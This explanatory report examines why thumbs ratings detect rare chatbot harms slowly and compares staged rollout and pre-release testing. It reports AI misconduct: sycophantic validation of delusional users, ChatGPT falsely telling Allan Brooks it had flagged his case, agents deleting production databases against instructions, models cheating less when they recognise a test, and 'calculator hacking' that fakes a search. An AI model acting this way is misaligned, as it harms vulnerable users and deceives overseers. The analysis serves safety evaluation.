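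The ratings may also have turned negative. Flattery that pleased people in a short trial could have become irritating over several days, and OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. However, users in the A/B test had liked the new version, and releasing it to more people of the same kind probably would not by itself reverse that result. Public complaints therefore probably did more than thumbs ratings to cause the rollback. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the daily positivity rate before and after the release, and when staff first read a written complaint about sycophancy.

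This is partly because a user who is flattered may enjoy it and click thumbs-up, while anyone who sees a screenshot in a public complaint can judge the response without being the target of the flattery. One user, deliberately testing ChatGPT as a professional tester might, mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, and the user showed others the result.

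An earlier warning had also come from outside the rating system. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders began receiving emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. These users were delighted, so their ratings would probably have been excellent. Someone had to read the emails to see that what they described was alarming.

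### Users in crisis

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The tally covers several versions of the model over a much longer period than the few days when HH was available, so it does not measure the harm done by the April update. It also cannot show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, since some of these people might have had one anyway.

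Users continued to have harmful conversations through the spring and summer after OpenAI removed HH. OpenAI had gone back to a version from late March, which employees called GG, and described its behaviour as more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI stayed with GG because it wanted to keep that version's improvements in maths, science and coding.

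The public reaction to HH therefore alerted OpenAI to a sudden change that many people found ridiculous, but it was much less effective at revealing the milder sycophancy that remained. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

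### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release. It also committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good, a rule that would have stopped the April update. It planned to improve its A/B tests, let some volunteers try new versions early and give direct feedback, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

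OpenAI has been less specific about thumbs ratings. It first said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, it wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It did not say whether thumbs ratings were still a reward signal, how much weight they had, or what had replaced them.

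The same post said that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits reflect a longer period of use than a click does, but they would not have caught the April fault, because HH's users were more likely to come back every day. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern at Meta, where new users who gave more hearts and thumbs-ups were more likely to still be active in their second week. Return visits are a weak check on approval because the two tend to rise together, and people who have become dependent on a chatbot will also return often.

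Commercial pressure could make it hard for companies to resist using such measures. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

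A stranger episode in 2026 showed that reward signals could still surprise OpenAI. *Where the goblins came from* describes how OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, and traces the habit to a reward signal that favoured them. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. The habit was harmless and easy to recognise once someone looked for it. Employees noticed it as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool.

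## How much harm can occur before ratings reveal it

A fault can do harm for some time before the developer learns of it, an interval called the detection delay. The developer can measure this delay in time or by the number of harmful responses the model gives before staff recognise the problem. The number of responses matters more for safety, because a two-day delay could mean three harmful responses on a small service and thousands on a large one.

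Researchers who build automated monitors also measure detection delay, but within a single conversation. In one experiment in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a safety classifier rescored each conversation after every turn, and the researchers compared how early different alarm rules detected harm. Such an alarm could stop a conversation in progress. A rating comes after the response, and the developer's staff usually read it later still, if at all.

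### Harmful responses before the fifth report

Suppose each harmful response has the same probability *s* of leading to a report that the developer recognises. This probability covers the user noticing the fault, disapproving and clicking, and the developer picking out the report. Let *E* be the expected number of harmful responses up to and including the first one that leads to a recognised report. The first response always counts as one, and with probability 1 − *s* it produces no such report and the wait begins again:

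*E* = 1 + (1 − *s*)*E*, so *E* = 1/*s*

A developer that needs *k* reports to be convinced goes through this wait *k* times, so the expected number of harmful responses is *k*/*s*.

| Probability of a recognised report (*s*) | Harmful responses before the first report | Before the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 50 |
| 2% | 50 | 250 |
| 0.6% | about 170 | about 830 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 50,000 |

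The 0.6% is the share of replies that Google's programmers rated. Using it for *s* is optimistic because it assumes that every rating of a harmful response is a thumbs-down and that staff recognise all of them. The figures are also averages, and at 0.6% there is a one-in-twenty chance that the first report will come only after about 500 or more harmful responses.

The formula does not include traffic because if a service grows tenfold, reports and harmful responses both arrive ten times as fast. A larger user base therefore shortens the delay in days but does not reduce the number of people harmed.

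The formula assumes that users report immediately and the developer fixes the fault as soon as it has enough reports. In practice, a patient may take a week to discover that a dose was wrong, and engineers may need another day to correct the model. If the total lag is *L* days and the model gives *r* harmful responses a day, the expected number of harmful responses becomes *k*/*s* + *rL*, so more traffic leads to more harm. A one-week lag adds 70 harmful responses at 10 a day and 18,200 at 2,600 a day.

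### A large service and a small one

The same calculation can give very different results for two hypothetical services. The large one produces 2.6 billion responses a day, matching Chatterji and colleagues' figure for ChatGPT in June 2025. One response in a million is harmful. Users give a thumbs-down to 0.6% of the harmful responses and 0.3% of the rest.

The service then gives 2,600 harmful responses a day, and about 16 of them receive a thumbs-down. If staff recognised every one, they would have five reports within eight hours. But users also give a thumbs-down to nearly 8 million other responses that day, so only about one in 500,000 is for a harmful response. A team that read 1,000 randomly chosen thumbs-down responses a day would find a harmful one about every 500 days, by which time the model would have given 1.3 million harmful responses.

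Safety labels would make harmful responses much easier to detect. Suppose 10% of users who click thumbs-down on a harmful response choose the safety label, compared with 0.1% of those who click it on any other response. Reviewers would then receive about 7,800 labelled complaints a day, one or two of them relevant. If they read them all, they would reach the fifth relevant complaint in about three days, after the model had given roughly 8,300 harmful responses.

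If the company instead had a language model read every complaint, and the model wrongly flagged one ordinary complaint in 1,000, it would flag about 7,800 complaints a day by mistake and at most 16 correctly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the same difficulty in searching for conversations about mental health emergencies, and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

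One harmful response in a million is not a far-fetched rate. In the same post, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If just 1% of the replies to those messages were harmful, they would account for one response in a million on their own. (The 1% is a guess.)

The small service gives 1,000 responses a day, one in 10,000 of them harmful, and its users click thumbs-down at the same rates. It produces one harmful response every ten days and receives a thumbs-down on one about once in four and a half years. Its staff could easily read all of the roughly three complaints they get a day, but almost none would be about a harmful response. By the time of the first one that was, about 170 people would have received a harmful response.

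### Why averages hide rare harm

A developer could avoid reading complaints one by one and watch the overall share of responses that get a thumbs-down. To compare an old version of a model with a new one, it needs roughly this many responses in each group:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two versions' thumbs-down rates. The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power).

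Detecting a rise in the thumbs-down rate from 0.30% to 0.33% takes about 550,000 responses per group, which a large chatbot can collect in minutes. But a fault has to be very common or very unpopular to cause such a rise. If users gave a thumbs-down to every faulty response, the fault would have to affect about one response in 3,300. If they gave a thumbs-down to only 0.6% of faulty responses, compared with 0.3% of other responses, the fault would have to affect one response in ten.

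The number of responses required grows with the square of the precision needed, so rare faults are far harder to detect. For a fault that affects one response in a million, the developer would need about 47 billion responses per group, even if every affected user clicked thumbs-down. The large service would have to split all its traffic between the two versions for 36 days, and the new version would give about 47,000 harmful responses during the test. The test would take around 11,000 years if only 0.6% of the harmful responses received a thumbs-down.

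A real test would need even more data, because the calculation assumes that responses are independent, but one annoyed user may click thumbs-down many times. Overall rates are therefore useless for detecting faults this rare, so a developer has to find them by examining individual conversations.

### Delays at Anthropic

Few developers have published when a fault began and ended. Anthropic has done so twice, in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which covers March and April 2026. Claude Code is the company's coding tool.

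| Fault | Start | First fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray Thai or Chinese characters and obvious errors in code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most probable next word | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
| Claude Code used less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
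| Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write briefly reduced coding quality | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The days in the table include the time spent finding and fixing the cause, so the detection delays were shorter. In both years, though, Anthropic found it hard to tell the first complaints from normal variation in user feedback. The server fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, 8,000 times the rate of harmful responses in the large-service example. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, as complaints became more frequent and persistent. On 29 August an unrelated change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and two days later the fault affected 16% of requests in its worst hour.

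These faults mainly reduced quality rather than safety. A clear report of a lethal dose would probably get faster attention than a complaint that Claude seemed less intelligent. But users could often see that something was wrong, and they would be less likely to notice a wrong dose that seemed plausible.

Besides alerting engineers to a problem, a user report can give them an example to examine, a benefit that the *k*/*s* formula leaves out. This matters because Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users have not reported. In 2026 the company said that users who sent written feedback through Claude Code or posted reproducible examples online had made the fixes possible. This is good evidence that detailed reports are valuable, but not that a thumbs-down without a comment is.

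Users can remain exposed to a problem after it is detected, as the change to Claude Code's default reasoning shows. Anthropic made the change to reduce waiting times, and users began complaining soon after. The company first tried to make the setting easier to find, and restored the old default only after more complaints.

### When late detection still helps

How much a detection delay matters depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. The table separates three cases.

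| Type of harm | Example | What a late report can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated and reversible | A chatbot gives customers the wrong refund deadline | The company corrects the answer and compensates customers who missed out |
| Cumulative | A user becomes more dependent or deluded over weeks | The company limits further harm, but the user may not fully recover |
| Irreversible at the first occurrence | A patient takes a fatal dose | The company protects later patients only |

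A delay of 830 responses may be tolerable when the harm is reversible, because the developer can keep a record of who received the faulty answer and contact them. Ratings are a reasonable safeguard in this case if users eventually notice the fault and the harm is easy to put right.

When harm builds up over many conversations, the important delay is how long each person has been harmed by the time someone complains. A hundred users may each be three weeks into a damaging series of conversations when the first of them complains. That report could help the others if the developer searched for similar conversations, but the person who made it has already gone through most of the harm. The *k*/*s* result still applies if it counts people instead of responses. If one affected person in 100 eventually makes a report that staff recognise, about 100 people will be affected for each such report.

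When a harm is irreversible, reporting comes too late for the first victim, even if users report every harmful response (*s* = 1) and the developer acts on the first report (*k* = 1). If users report only 0.6% of harmful responses, the average is about 170 victims. To avoid these harms, the developer has to prevent the response or stop it from taking effect.

### Agents that act before anyone reads the output

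A chatbot's advice usually does harm only if a person follows it, which gives that person some time to question it. An AI agent can run commands, delete files or send payments itself, so the harm may be done before anyone has read the output.

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental businesses. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that also held the live data. The deletion took about nine seconds and required no confirmation from Crane.

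No rating could have arrived in time to prevent the disruption, which Crane said lasted 30 hours. His complaint, which was far more detailed than a thumbs-down and drew millions of views, came afterward. He could write it only because the damage was obvious. An agent that quietly altered a few reservations might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

PocketOS recovered because its cloud provider, Railway, kept separate disaster backups and restored the data within half an hour of Railway's chief executive speaking to Crane. Railway already delayed some deletions so that customers could reverse them, but the agent had used an older route without that protection. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway then extended its 48-hour delay. A delay like this leaves time to reverse an otherwise permanent action after someone complains.

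A similar incident preceded the one at PocketOS. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, despite an instruction to freeze all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. A developer that learns from its own users' reports protects only its own product, and wide publicity for the Replit incident did not prevent the one at PocketOS, which involved different companies and a different agent.

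### Allan Brooks

The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, shows that harm can accumulate while a user is unable to recognise it, and that his reports can fail even after he does. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of Brooks's ChatGPT transcripts. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands.

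Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT took place in May 2025, after OpenAI had rolled back its sycophantic update. He later sued the company, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) gives his account. According to the complaint, the conversations began with a question about pi and took up more than 300 hours over 21 days. Brooks contacted the US National Security Agency and Canadian police to warn them about his discoveries. He also asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it assured him that the work was real.

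Brooks had doubts, but he took them to the chatbot, and its answers removed his reason to complain to anyone else. He stopped believing in his discoveries after he described them to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were true near zero. Brooks himself took about three weeks to detect the problem, and he needed an outside source to do so.

He then asked ChatGPT to report the problem to OpenAI. It replied that it would escalate the conversation, and later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and marked the case for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no such ability. Another distressed user Adler describes, who died in April 2025, also believed he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT. False assurances like these can delay detection, because someone who thinks they have already reported a problem may not report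 it again.

Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological effects he had experienced and offered full transcripts. After an automated exchange, support explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and manage its memories. When he objected and asked for the case to go to the safety or legal team, he received general advice about hallucinations and a suggestion to give bad responses a thumbs-down, which would have told the company much less than his specific written warning. He sent more detail and excerpts, and again got no reply that engaged with them.

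According to the complaint, a support agent acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". This came after several emails, in which Adler saw no sign that the reports had reached anyone who could change the product. In the formula, *s* was close to zero for Brooks's early messages, even though he had noticed the problem, disapproved of it and reported it.

Adler also ran automated classifiers on the transcripts. According to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, OpenAI had developed these tools in research with MIT and released them publicly earlier that year. In one conversation with more than 200 ChatGPT messages, the classifiers flagged:

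- 83.2% of the messages for excessive validation
- 85.9% for unwavering agreement
- 90.9% for affirming that the user was unique

Adler told Nolan (2025) that OpenAI's classifiers could detect ChatGPT's over-validation, but that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved responses to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks in long sessions.

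The flags came from one conversation, and Adler notes that the rate varied between conversations. Before using the classifiers to alert reviewers, OpenAI would also need to know how often they flag friendly, harmless chats. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) develops detectors for psychological risk factors in chatbot responses. It notes that these factors describe the model's behaviour and that researchers have yet to establish which of them predict harm to users. But a classifier does not depend on the user's approval, so it could have drawn a reviewer's attention while Brooks still believed what ChatGPT was telling him.

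Brooks recovered enough to describe what had happened, but some people do not. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that similar spirals its researchers studied had ruined relationships and careers, and that one participant died by suicide.

### How far staged rollout and rollback limit the harm

Even if ratings detect faults poorly, developers can limit the harm by keeping faults brief and limited to few users. They can release an update to 1% of users, watch for problems, expand gradually, and restore the old version if something goes wrong. Restoring the old version took OpenAI about a day in April 2025.

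Staged rollout mainly reduces the harm done during the lag. In the large service example, a full release produces 2,600 harmful responses a day, five reports are needed, and the lag is a week. Releasing the faulty version to everyone would lead to about 830 harmful responses before the fifth report and 18,200 during the lag, or roughly 19,000 in total. Releasing it to 1% of users would reduce the number during the lag to 182 and the total to about 1,000.

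Releasing a model to a small share of users first doesn't reduce the harm that occurs before the fifth report, because a smaller group also sends fewer reports. If staff recognised every report, the fifth would arrive within eight hours at full release, but would take about 32 days at 1%. A developer that expanded the release after a week would usually do so before it had enough reports, and would then expose everyone to the fault.

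A first stage with no recognised reports is also weak evidence of safety. A harm common enough to produce three recognised reports on average still has about a 5% chance of producing none. One day at 1% of the large service's traffic gives 26 million responses. With *s* at 0.6%, a day without a recognised report would rule out, with 95% confidence, only harms more common than about one response in 52,000. At full release, a harm at that rate would still occur 50,000 times a day.

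Anthropic was already releasing changes to small "canary" groups in 2025, but its tests did not capture the faults that users were reporting. After the 2026 faults, it promised that any change that might make the model less capable would have a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which the change stays at a limited stage for longer. This would probably help with faults that appear quickly, but it would help less with a fault like the server error, which grew twentyfold more than three weeks later because of a different change.

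Rollback also helps only if the old version is safer than the new one. Brooks's delusions developed after OpenAI had restored an earlier GPT-4o, so the rollback did not protect him. And a developer cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

Cumulative harms, such as a delusion that builds over three weeks or a gradual loss of skill, also won't show up in a one-week stage, and extending every stage to several months would make frequent updates impossible. Gradual release can reduce the number of people who suffer an irreversible harm, but it can't help those in the first group. To protect them, developers need safeguards that work before the harm occurs, such as a confirmation step before an agent deletes data or a check on drug doses before the patient sees them.

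## How ratings compare with testing before release

Developers can also test a model for faults before releasing it. Most of these tests put no user at risk, and the grader can know the right answer. A tester who asks about methotrexate can check the reply against the correct weekly dose, whereas a rating depends on the patient spotting the error. Testers can also look for harms that no user would report, either because the user wanted the harmful answer or because it hurts someone else.

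Testers can try only a limited number of prompts, most of which somebody thought of in advance. A large chatbot answers billions of messages a day, many of them about things no tester considered.

### What each kind of test can find

A fixed test set is a list of prompts that a developer runs on every candidate model. If a question has a known answer, a program can check the response against that answer. For open-ended prompts, developers often have a second language model grade the response against written criteria. Because the prompts stay the same, the developer can compare versions of the model. A set of dosing questions would probably expose the methotrexate error on its first run if it included a question about that drug.

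Fixed test sets become less reliable over time because their answers leak onto the public web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted its answers. Developers also make mistakes when running tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on how it tested that model, first gave incorrect scores for HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because OpenAI had misconfigured the test. The company corrected the scores 19 days after publishing the card.

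In expert trials, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", staff talk to the model freely and judge how it behaves. Staff can catch faults that nobody has written a test for, as when OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. However, a small team sees few conversations, and its members are unlikely to use a chatbot as a lonely or delusional person would. Their judgments also involve taste, as OpenAI acknowledges, which makes the results hard to weigh against numerical scores.

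Red teamers try to make the model misbehave, and they can change tactics when it refuses. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, automated attackers adjusted their approach over several messages, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help across a set number of attempts. Red teaming is well suited to detecting dangerous help that users want and would rate highly. A successful attack shows that the model can fail but gives little idea of how often it will fail in ordinary use, and an unsuccessful one may only mean that the attackers weren't clever enough.

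Safety evaluations overlap with fixed test sets and red teaming but focus on harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines them as tests of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be. They cover requests for harmful help as well as innocent requests that carry a risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug.

Testing before release can detect declines in safety that some users would welcome. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model handled conversations about biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5 did, but handled tracking and surveillance worse. Someone trying to track a former partner would probably have liked the second change.

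Error rates on safety evaluations can be mistaken for error rates in ordinary use. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around difficult real conversations in which its existing models were not yet responding well. Hard cases make differences between models easier to see, but OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A model that fails 10% of such cases might fail once in ten thousand ordinary conversations or once in a million.

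A small A/B test is the only one of these checks that exposes members of the public to the new version, but it also lets the developer see how real people use that version, including in ways nobody planned. If the developer judges the result by thumbs and return visits, the test will miss the same problems that ratings miss. Having independent graders also assess a sample of responses from both groups would make the test much more informative about safety.

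### Whether developers now test for sycophancy and wellbeing

OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy in April 2025, but both it and Anthropic have since published results on sycophancy or closely related problems. In October 2025 OpenAI added test sets for mental health and for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Its GPT-6 Astra tests, from September 2026, include emotional reliance among users under 18, as well as conversations about self-harm and violence in which the model can recognise the danger only by considering the messages together.

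In testing, Anthropic found markedly less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring both is sensible because a developer who penalised only flattery could end up with a needlessly harsh model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers suicide, self-harm and disordered eating.

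A developer can publish a safety score without letting it decide whether a model is released. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and Anthropic released it anyway. The company had found that safety instructions in its app's system prompt improved the responses, so the decision may have been reasonable. But the published results don't show how bad a score would have stopped the release.

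### The rule of three

If a model passes every trial, the developer can work out how often it might still fail. Let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance that *n* independent trials produce no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The table applies the rule to a service with 2.6 billion responses a day, the same volume as the large service considered earlier.

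| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Harmful responses a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 26 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.6 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 26,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 2,600 |

The last column gives an upper limit, and the true number could be zero, but a few thousand trials without a failure are poor evidence that a very large service is safe.

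The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the graders catch every failure. If they catch only 80%, ruling out a one-in-a-million fault takes 3.75 million trials instead of 3 million. A grader that wrongly flags one good response in 1,000 would also produce about 3,000 false alarms in 3 million trials, and someone would have to check them before concluding that the run had no failures.

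Testers can find a rare fault far more easily when they know where to look. In an invented example, one message in 10,000 is a question about a drug dose, and the model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of those questions, so one response in a million is dangerous. A developer would need to test 3 million randomly chosen messages for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, but only 300 dosing questions for the same chance. If ratings produced a recognised report for 0.6% of dangerous answers, about 170 people would receive a dangerous answer before the first such report. Targeted testing has this advantage only if someone thinks to test drug doses.

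### Where tests differ from real use

People start using chatbots for new purposes after testers have written their prompts. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. A test set from early 2024 could have been thorough for its time and still have missed much of what later went wrong.

Testing before release can also miss problems that develop over long conversations. Allan Brooks spent more than 300 hours talking to ChatGPT, and its replies came to seem reasonable to him partly because of everything it had already told him. A tester who sends the same model one message claiming a mathematical breakthrough may get a sensible answer. Developers can have another language model play the user over many turns, but running millions of three-week conversations would be impractical, and a simulated user may not become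 attached or deluded the way a person does.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The result comes from a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

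Anthropic checks its models' internal activity, as well as what they write, for signs that they recognise they are being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company linked internal recognition of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the audit results.

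In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models acted as agents when they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring did, and a false description shifted performance in the opposite direction from a true one.

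The two findings are compatible, since peralice's added line also hinted at what the test was measuring. Either way, 3 million trials without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate only for prompts that the model responds to as it would to real ones.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Running millions of trials for every possible harm is expensive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to estimate rare failures from far fewer prompts. Their method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that nearly always gets a refusal may still produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. The method has three steps:

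1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every prompt in a small test set, by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.
2. Take the ten highest values and fit a curve to show how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts grows.
3. Extend the curve to the number of prompts expected after release.

Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. The curve has the form:

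−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* come from the test results. Suppose *Q* is 0.01% for one prompt in 100 and 0.1% for one in 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log *Q* has fallen from 4 to 3, a drop of a quarter for a tenfold increase in prompts. Two more drops of a quarter bring it to 2.25 at 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 at 100,000. The forecast is therefore that the worst prompt in 100,000 will succeed about 2% of the time, though no prompt in the test succeeded nearly that often. (The figures are invented.)

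Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the models and sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ten.

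A developer could still use a forecast that is only accurate to within a factor of ten to judge whether to expect a failure in the first week or the first decade. The bigger uncertainty is how far the forecasts can be extrapolated. The largest deployments in these experiments had a thousand times as many prompts as the test, but a day of ChatGPT traffic has more than a million times as many prompts as a 1,000-prompt test. Most of the experiments also measured the chance of one particular sentence or keyword, which is easier to compute than the chance of any harmful answer.

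The forecasts depend on real prompts resembling the test prompts. They also cover only behaviours that someone has decided to measure, so they miss faults that nobody anticipated.

### Running a new model on past conversations

Developers can get more realistic prompts from conversations that people have already had. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. Two of the researchers, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, had earlier run the experiments in which models learned to manipulate simulated users. Their newer method works as follows:

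1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and remove details that identify the user.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use a language model to count known kinds.
5. After release, make the same counts on real traffic and compare them with the forecast.

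The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing prohibited sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. They improved the method after GPT-5.4 came out, so the final forecasts were not entirely pre-release, but they made them before looking at the results.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three GPT-5-series releases, the rate of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and OpenAI's sets of difficult prompts did so in seven. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where both methods predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 responses.

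Forecasts of the exact rates were less impressive. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Many rates hardly changed between models, so assuming the previous model's rates also produced good forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories but no more accurate on average. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and those changes matter most for a release decision.

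The simulation's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real systems. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

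Calculator hacking is also the method's best success. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and nobody had designed a test for it. When the researchers later simulated that release, their automated search found it. Ratings would have been a poor way to discover it, because the user may get a correct answer and believe that the model looked it up. However, this was the only new kind of misalignment in the period, and it was fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence that the method would find a rarer one.

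The simulation also largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each conventional test set. Typical giveaways in the conventional tests were exam-style questions and instructions to produce a file with a standard name.

OpenAI says the method, at the scale of its experiments, can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At 2.6 billion responses a day, such a behaviour could still occur up to 13,000 times daily. Finding a new behaviour is harder than counting a known one. When the researchers searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 responses for new misbehaviour, they assumed their search would reliably notice only a behaviour that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten such behaviours, they could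 rule out only those more common than about one in 35,000 responses. By the rule of three, a perfect search that needed only one example could have ruled out anything more common than about one in 230,000.

Because the method replaces one response at a time, it can show what a new model would write to someone already 200 messages into a delusion, but not whether that model would have prevented the delusion. Early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, though the researchers were measuring faults visible in a single response.

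The ChatGPT sample also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, software built on OpenAI's models, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Hitzig and colleagues point out that outside evaluators have even less data because companies usually can't share private conversations. When the researchers used the public WildChat collection instead, the average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44 times.

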